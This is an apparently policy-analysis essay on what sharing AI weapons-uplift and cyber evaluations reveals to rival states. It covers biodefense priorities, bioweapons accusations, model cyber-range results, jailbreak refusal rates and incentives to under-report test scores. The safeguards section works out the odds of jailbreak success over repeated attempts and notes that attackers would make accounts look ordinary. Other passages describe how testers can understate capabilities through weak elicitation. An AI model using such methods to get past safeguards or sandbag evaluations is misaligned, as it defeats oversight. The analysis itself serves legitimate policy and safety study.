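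Omissions are harder to interpret. A state might leave out a threat because it has a good vaccine or because it doubts that AI could help an attacker. It might also consider the subject so sensitive that it keeps those questions in a separate test.

A rival with a secret weapons program could use these clues to choose a threat that the state does not expect. It might also learn how much the state knows about that program. If a question described a technique that only the rival's own scientists had developed, the rival would realize that the technique had leaked and start looking for a spy.

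The clues are weaker when a company wrote the test without government help, because the topics then reflect the views of the company's specialists.

### Estimating what the rival learns

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a rough idea of how much a rival could learn from the topics alone. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a given threat is a priority. It expects a threat to appear in the tests 80% of the time if it is a priority and 20% of the time if it is not. If the threat does appear, the chance that it is a priority becomes:

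(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The chance has tripled, but the threat is still probably not a priority. The number of questions about a threat can be stronger evidence. If half of all priority threats get more than 50 questions and only 5% of other threats do, then a threat with more than 50 questions has about a 53% chance of being a priority, up from 10%.

The state could confuse the rival by adding decoys, which are threats it tests but does not consider priorities. If decoys raise the chance that a non-priority threat is tested from 20% to 60%, seeing a threat in the tests raises the rival's estimate that it is a priority from 10% to only about 13%. The table applies the same figures to 100 possible threats, of which 10 are priorities.

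| | Priorities in the tests | Other threats in the tests | Chance that a tested threat is a priority | Chance that an untested threat is a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoys | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% | 3% |
| With decoys | 8 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 13% | 5% |

### What decoys cost

In this example, decoys increase the number of topics from 26 to 62. If the testers are limited to 1,000 questions, the average topic gets 16 instead of 38. For a topic on which a model answers about half the questions correctly, the margin of error grows from roughly ±16 percentage points to ±24. The testers could then miss a large improvement in a dangerous ability. To keep the original precision, they would need about 2,400 questions, and specialists would have to write and check about 1,400 of them on subjects the state did not consider urgent.

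The decoy questions would also have to be good, because a rival's scientists would probably notice if some topics were shallow or out of date. But good questions contain weapons knowledge that could leak. The state could not drop the decoys a year later either, because the rival would compare the two versions of the test and see which topics had disappeared.

Decoys would also dilute the total score, because most of it would come from threats that the state does not consider priorities. A model could become much more helpful with one feared weapon and barely change the total. However, a decoy might expose a danger that the government had wrongly dismissed.

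### What is already public

The United States publishes much of what a rival might hope to infer from its choice of tests. Its list of "select agents" names the pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess. The Secretary of Homeland Security also makes "material threat determinations", formal findings that an agent threatens national security. These feed into *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, a public list from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, of the threats for which the government wants vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. The list includes anthrax, botulism, Ebola and tularemia.

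Spending is partly public too. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* describes how Congress provided $5.6 billion in advance for ten years of countermeasure purchases beginning in 2004. A rival could compare the purchases with the list of threats and look for those against which the United States has bought little.

Even weaknesses in US biodefense are often public. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended changes to how the health department manages gaps in the national stockpile, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa that spring. The government had also broken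 up parts of the intelligence and homeland security offices responsible for biological threats. According to a workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, many experts considered the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

All this reduces how much a rival can learn from a test. Suppose the rival is already 90% sure that a threat is a priority because it is on the public list. With the earlier figures and no decoys, seeing the threat in the tests would raise that to only 97%, while not seeing it would lower it to 69%. A state may therefore reveal more by leaving out a well-known threat than by including it.

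But the public lists leave out a great deal. ASPR's is in alphabetical order, so it does not show which threats the government ranks highest. One entry is simply "Emerging infectious diseases", whereas testers have to choose particular examples. The lists also name agents without describing how someone might obtain, produce or use them, which tests do cover. Testers often discard questions that an internet search could answer, so the remaining ones indicate which obstacles specialists believe still protect the public and which of them AI might remove.

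Tests are also more current than the government's biodefense documents. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* notes that the government last updated its National Biodefense Strategy in 2022 and that the Pentagon published its Biodefense Posture Review in 2023, and it calls for new versions of both. A test written for this year's models reflects specialists' current views, including on dangers that did not exist when officials wrote those documents.

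For the United States, then, revealing that its tests cover the threats on its public list would do little harm, but revealing which steps they cover, and in what depth, would do more. The United States could build the tests it shares around the public list, with the same number of questions on every threat. The rival would then learn almost nothing new from the choice of topics, and testers would not need decoys, but they would still have to decide which steps to ask about. A state that publishes less about its biodefense would reveal more by sharing the same kind of test.

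### The American projects disclosed in 2001

A second risk of showing defensive work to a rival is that the rival will see it, or claim to see it, as preparation for an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing biological weapons but permits defensive work, which can look like weapons development.

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been secretly imitating the main steps that a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. The article, by Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, explained that officials wanted to understand the threat better. The disclosures concerned three projects:

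- The Defense Department built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts. It wanted to see how easily others could do the same and whether such a plant would give itself away. The department stated that the plant had made only harmless substitutes for biological agents.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified bacterial strain that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, in order to test an American vaccine against it. The Pentagon stated that work had not begun.
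- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb because it feared that the real one was for sale. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse or other parts that would have made it a working weapon.

The projects resemble the threat model behind a weapons-uplift test, although they involved physical work. Each also revealed something about American priorities. The second showed that officials were not sure their vaccine would protect people against a specific foreign strain, and a rival might look for that kind of gap in a set of test questions.

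The White House insisted that all the work complied with the convention. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called this reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same work. The official also worried that other governments would now find it easier to pass off questionable research as biodefense.

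Few governments complained in public, but this may not reflect what they thought, because the attacks of 11 September came a week later. American allies said privately that they would have protested openly if sympathy had not outweighed their anger, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

The timing was also awkward because, weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft protocol meant to strengthen enforcement of the convention. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied that the decision had anything to do with keeping the projects secret, but complained that the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense".

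James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, doubted the disclosures would matter much even if the projects were illegal. He told Brugger that arguable violations seldom become big issues unless some party takes them up for unrelated reasons.

### Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had such reasons in 2022. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia, soon after invading Ukraine, stepped up a decade-old disinformation campaign about American-funded laboratories there. Russia now had documents that it said came from captured laboratories, and in September it presented its case at a formal meeting of the convention's members.

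Part of that case rested on the same inference a rival would draw from a set of tests. In *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022), Russia complained that the pathogens under study included potential biological weapons but did not match Ukraine's main health problems, such as measles and tuberculosis. It also argued that one institute in Odessa held too many samples of dangerous bacteria for peaceful purposes, given that Ukraine had had no recent mass outbreaks of the diseases they cause. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Russia had asked outright why the laboratories chose those pathogens.

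The laboratories had an innocent reason to concentrate on dangerous pathogens, because they were working under a 2005 agreement to stop such pathogens and expertise from being used for weapons. The choice of pathogens was about as likely if the program was defensive as if it was offensive, so by Bayes' rule it should barely have changed anyone's mind. Russia also suggested that projects on diseases in migratory birds were a search for ways to spread infection. According to Quinn (2022), in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, the United States replied that the projects supported an international effort to understand avian influenza.

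Most governments that took a position did not believe Russia. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, found that 42 states rejected the claims at the September meeting. Eight accused no one but supported Russia's use of the process and suggested that the United States and Ukraine had questions to answer. On 2 November the UN Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it, three members voted against, and ten abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022).

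The accusations have persisted nevertheless. In June 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said it had evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories abroad, including some in Ukraine, and accused officials of covering this up. The announcement, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), alleged risky research but not weapons work. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter from George Mason University, replied that none of the material supported the allegations and that two of its four slides came from a Russian disinformation briefing. Russian state media publicized the announcement widely. A week after it, *Ukraine's Labs Were Never Peaceful Facilities But Studied Biological Warfare Agents* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the state outlet Sputnik, reported a Russian general's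 claims about which pathogens the laboratories had studied.

### How a rival could misuse a test

An AI test involves no pathogens, so a rival would struggle to argue that it broke the convention, but the rival could still present the test as evidence of intent. A file of attack plans, each graded by government experts for its chance of success, would look terrible on television, and few viewers would know that human trials routinely produce such files. Decoys could make the accusation harder to answer, because the testing state would have to explain why it had studied threats it did not consider important.

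China's role in 2022 matters because the United States is now discussing AI risks with it. At the September meeting, China submitted its own list of questions for the United States, and it justified its Security Council vote partly by saying that Russia's questions had gone unanswered.

Secrecy offers limited protection against such accusations. Russia made these accusations long before it had the documents, and it told the convention's members that American secrecy only confirmed its suspicions. A state that refused to show its tests might face the same argument.

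Exchanging similar tests might help, since each state would find it awkward to denounce the other for questions much like its own. But Russia received American help under the same kind of program, and worked with American scientists on biological research and safety until it ended the cooperation in 2014. In 2022 it still cited that kind of work in Ukraine as evidence of a weapons program.

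## What the results reveal about frontier models

A weapons-uplift result also describes the model tested. A rival with no interest in weapons could use it to judge how capable the model is, how fast its developer is improving, what the model costs to run and how well its safeguards hold. Published cyber tests show how much of this a rival could learn from a few figures.

### What one published test disclosed

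On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, where it followed many of the usual practices for defending a company network. AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

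AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, which AISI ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%, even allowing for luck. Median cost fell by 61% and median time by 64% from one Astra model to the next. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. At $168 per break-in, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 break-ins to networks like this one, though a state running its own model would face different costs.

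A rival could also see how fast the models were improving. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the much harder range only seven months later.

The figures could also mislead a rival. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A rival that saw the results of only one of these tests would misjudge what the models can do.

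A verdict alone can disclose a lot about an unreleased model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Anyone who knew the definitions could tell roughly what the next model might do and how large an advance it was.

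### Topic scores, safeguards and elicitation

Scores by topic show where a model is weak. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores on Irregular's tests rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. The evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. A rival worried about attacks by the newer model might therefore spend more on detecting intruders. Perfect scores are less informative, because they do not show whether the model could complete harder tasks.

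Safeguard test results can help people bypass the safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also disclosed that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so an attacker would know to make an account look ordinary. A list of the prompts that worked would help an attacker most, but OpenAI could withhold it and still publish the refusal rate.

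A rival can estimate the gain from elicitation when testers report results at several levels of effort. AISI plots how far models get through The Last Ones against the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that they process. If a model is still making progress when it reaches the token limit, a rival can infer that it would get further with a higher limit.

### American and British assessments of Chinese models

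The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had published five reports on Chinese models by the summer of 2026. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That November CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

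The gap looked smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), at least for cyber ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

CAISI also found weak safeguards. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

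CAISI and UK AISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an exploit it can build from each. The other was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

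| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, partly because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

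The text of the assessment names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refers to the others only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". A rival could still narrow down which models these were. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, so it may have been the closed model with that score.

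The ExploitBench scores suggest that the leading American group probably included models much stronger than Claude Mythos Preview, unless the testers had changed their methods. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gave Mythos Preview 57.2%, while the group averaged 76.2%. If the group had consisted of Mythos Preview and one other model, the other would have needed about 95%. However, GLM-5.2's score did change between the two reports, and was only 21.4% in the earlier one.

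A country that tests a rival's model can reveal what its own models can do. To measure the gap between American and Chinese models, CAISI and AISI tested American models with system-level safeguards disabled, versions that Chinese testers could not obtain, and published the results.

China also has reason to expect that Washington would use any shared results against it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official for Just Security, recommends using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models.

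### Why closed models have more to lose

Many of the best Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numerical parameters that determine how they behave. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need the developer's permission or have to send the developer its questions. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards and test it again.

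The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can reach them only through services their developers control. Chinese testers with access could test the public versions, but the safeguards would be on and the developer could monitor the testing. If the two states exchanged full scores for their best released models, China would mostly give the United States information it could get for itself, while the United States would give China results it could not get any other way.

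Three things reduce this imbalance. American developers already publish extensive test results, while Chinese developers do not, according to Just Security. Chinese companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. Outsiders may not get the best performance from an open-weight model. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. China's most valuable secrets in an exchange might therefore be its elicitation methods and unreleased models.

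Some former American officials see talks on AI safety as a way to learn about China's AI development. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks help the United States "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good argument for the United States to continue the talks, but it also gives China a reason to disclose little in them.

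### How quickly a capability secret ages

Information about a model's ability loses value as other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights a month earlier, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

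The estimated lag is longer for cyber ability, which matters more here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model.

An ability measured in a newly released American model may therefore be available to anyone in a downloadable model within three to seven months. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a secret about an unreleased model could last longer. Such a secret may also be short-lived, as when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI launched it about a week later.

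Waiting six months before sharing a score would make it much less sensitive, but also much less useful, because a state that wants to know whether its rival is keeping a promise cares most about the rival's newest model. Some information would stay sensitive even after the delay. An elicitation method might work on the next generation of models, and a series of old scores would still show how fast a developer had been improving.

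### When knowing a rival's ability makes a race safer

Keeping ability secret can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled two states racing to build a powerful and risky technology. Each state *i* has an ability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is:

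e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a lead in performance determines who wins. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 95% if *m* is 6. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is "enmity", or how much a state minds losing.

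When the states learn each other's abilities, they may discover that they are far apart. The leader can then be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard gains little by neglecting safety. If they discover instead that they are nearly level, both have a strong reason to sacrifice safety.

The abilities in this example are invented, and it uses the extreme case of the model, in which the better performer always wins. Enmity (*η*) is 0.9 and the leader's ability (*x*) is 1.2. If each state knows only its own ability, the leader chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*). If both abilities are known, the leader chooses the gap between the two abilities divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1.

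| Chance of disaster | Rival far behind (ability 0.3) | Rival close behind (ability 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state knows only its own ability | 37% | 37% |
| Both states know both abilities | 0% | 89% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible gaps, openness is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option when *m* rises above about 6. Greater enmity generally makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know.

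Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Credible information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed a close rival's ability and set off the space race. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since nobody can measure decisiveness directly.

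It is hard to say which case AI resembles. A lag of a few months could be small or large, because ability in the race model is not measured in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in a technology's early stages, and in 2023 they warned that excitement about language models might be hype. Progress since then makes it less safe to assume that the AI race is still in its early stages. Timing is also a problem, because the two states may not know whether they are close in ability until they have exchanged results.

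### Why a rival would suspect under-reporting

A state that has promised its models will not help anyone build weapons wants low scores. It may also want to avoid provoking a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same.

A state can under-report without falsifying anything. Its testers can use a smaller budget, put less effort into elicitation, leave the safeguards on or make fewer attempts. Kimi K3 completed the range The Last Ones once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success, and could then have truthfully reported that the model never completed the range.

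Honest tests can also produce scores that are too low. AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. A rival would therefore struggle to tell whether a low score reflected a weak model, a half-hearted test or deliberate deception. Delays in publishing results are just as ambiguous. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do, according to the former official writing in Just Security.

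Companies often have an incentive to overstate their models' abilities, because high scores attract customers. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months using benchmarks it had chosen in advance. A rival state could compare what a company tells its customers with what the company's government reports under an agreement. The rival would also have more reason to believe the government when it reports a high score for a dangerous ability than a low one, since a state gains little by exaggerating its own violations.

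Once a model is public, a rival can run some of the tests itself. Safeguards tend to lower a model's score, so the public version's score is a rough minimum for what the model can do without them. If a state had reported a score of 20% and its rival got 40% from the public version, the state would have to explain the difference. A rival can't check reported results this way if the model is never released.

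## Whether the hazard is overstated

Some specialists think that biosecurity researchers exaggerate information hazards. Four of their arguments apply to sharing weapons-uplift tests: a major rival already knows how to make weapons, much of the material is public, attackers are held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of information, and secrecy itself does harm. These arguments are mostly about weapons knowledge and have little bearing on other secrets that sharing a test could reveal, such as how capable a state's unreleased models are.

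### Rivals with their own weapons experts

A state that has run a weapons program probably has people who know more about the subject than most test designers do. When Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested 18 models for dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it made the related assumption that help with troubleshooting experiments would give "significant uplift" to individuals and to groups with tens of researchers, but only moderate uplift to groups with hundreds.

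Many existing tests also concern beginners. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it would be much harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define in original research. Until such studies exist, most test results will be of little interest to a rival's weapons scientists.

But a state's knowledge may be uneven. Its experts may have fallen behind on newer techniques, and they may never talk to the people who test its AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory said it had no access to more hazardous private datasets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Governments also withhold information from people in their own countries who could use it. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert complains that companies screening synthetic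 DNA orders can get only some of the sequences the government considers dangerous.

Even a rival that learns nothing from a test can leak it. Suppose any government holding the test has a 5% chance of leaking it each year (an invented figure), and that leaks are independent. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is 40% if one government holds the test and 64% if two do.

### What is already public

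AI developers publish reports on their new models, and these often describe biological and chemical tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed such reporting by eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. The companies published scores, and Anthropic also said which results would concern it. The companies generally withheld the questions in their private tests and the rubrics for human trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports and found that each contained useful details missing from the other two.

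China's published results are also detailed. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory released scores for each of its 18 models on open biological and chemical benchmarks. The table shows some of the biological results.

| | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Troubleshooting protocols | Hazardous biological knowledge | Harmful biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 60.5% | n/a |
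| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 50.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen-3-32b | 18.9% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 19.0% |

The laboratory did not spare Chinese companies. One Alibaba model refused only 1.3% of the openly dangerous questions in a chemistry test.

The laboratory also published the "yellow lines" beyond which it thought a model would need stronger safeguards. It set the line for laboratory troubleshooting at 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on the first two tests in the table (61.6% and 21.0%). A model with a lower average error rate would make fewer errors than the experts. The closest model was o4-mini, at about 45%. The laboratory suspected that models might already have crossed the line if testers had tried harder to elicit their abilities, so it could not rule out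 that most models were in the "yellow zone".

The laboratory's threat model was public too, but only in outline. It covered four kinds of attacker, three kinds of threat and six stages of an attack. The laboratory said that firmer conclusions would require more detailed threat modeling. It ran no human trials of biological or chemical uplift, and reported scores in those subjects for whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

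Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying risk framework with the laboratory, publishes similar figures on a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers. In the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests in one biology test. The references in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) list a second version of the two organizations' framework, issued in July 2026.

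In February 2026 Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's test results for five of its seven risk areas, leaving out biology and chemistry. The update concentrated on risks from AI agents, which may fully explain the omission, though a rival might wonder whether the newer biological results were too alarming to publish.

All this shows that states can share a good deal without obvious harm, but the public material is not representative of the unpublished material, because people published what they thought was safe. The developers of WMDP, the benchmark behind the "hazardous knowledge" column, removed the most sensitive information before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and AI safety assessments for biological weapons remains confidential.

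Open benchmarks are poor evidence that a model is safe. All 18 models tested beat the experts on WMDP's biology questions, including an Alibaba model with only 7 billion parameters, which scored 73.5%. A rival would learn more from harder private tests, which a state has most reason to protect.

### Whether attackers lack skill or information

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that information is only part of what a biological attack requires, because attackers must also make, test and release the agent. If practical skill is the main obstacle, leaked AI test results would help them little.

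The best evidence for this view is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no instruction in biology, and had to work out which materials they needed. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

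Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, a large effect in either direction remains possible. People with AI did make more progress, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

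For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. Most were surprised by the result, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial.

The trial strengthens the sceptics' case about terrorists. Eight weeks with a model that answers follow-up questions did little to help beginners finish, so a leaked list of questions and answers would probably help even less.

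*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper published two months before the trial's results, disputes the importance of "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey discuss a lone extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They use these cases to identify the elements of success in a technical project that a language model can explain. They then questioned three models from 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

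These dialogues show what a model can explain. The trial measured what beginners did with such explanations, so it is better evidence about beginners, especially since it used newer models. But it may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and that 40% never showed the models a picture of their work. Ho and Berg warned before the trial that such studies might be too short and their participants less motivated than real attackers.

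Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. Ho and Berg separate bodily skill, which people learn by doing, from other know-how that specialists seldom write down. AI may be good at expressing the second kind. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which 456 people answered questions about teaching, some with guidance drawn from experts' tacit knowledge. The models explained that knowledge better than the experts did, though teaching is very different from laboratory work.

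If Brent and McKelvey are even partly right, the answer key to a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test is more dangerous than the sceptics think, because it puts practical know-how into words.

The argument from skill is also weaker for a rival state than for a terrorist group. A state can employ trained laboratory staff, so its obstacle is more likely to be a lack of information, especially if it has never had a weapons program.

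The need for skill is not permanent either. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that automation and outsourcing may remove some practical obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around the others. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, and that it may become possible to automate laboratory work.

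### The costs of secrecy

Ho and Berg found that, apart from open benchmarks, most companies' biological tests came with too little detail for outsiders to tell what they measured. In one human trial, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

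The range of possible scores is not a weapons secret. The companies also often left out how they elicited the models' abilities, whether that elicitation was sufficient and who did the red-teaming. Some elicitation techniques are sensitive, but a developer could at least disclose how long its testers worked and whether they removed the safeguards. Ho and Berg accept that companies have good reasons to withhold some details, but doubt that information hazards are "the full story". A company that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay or restrict its product, so it has an incentive to test weakly or report too little, and secrecy makes this harder to notice.

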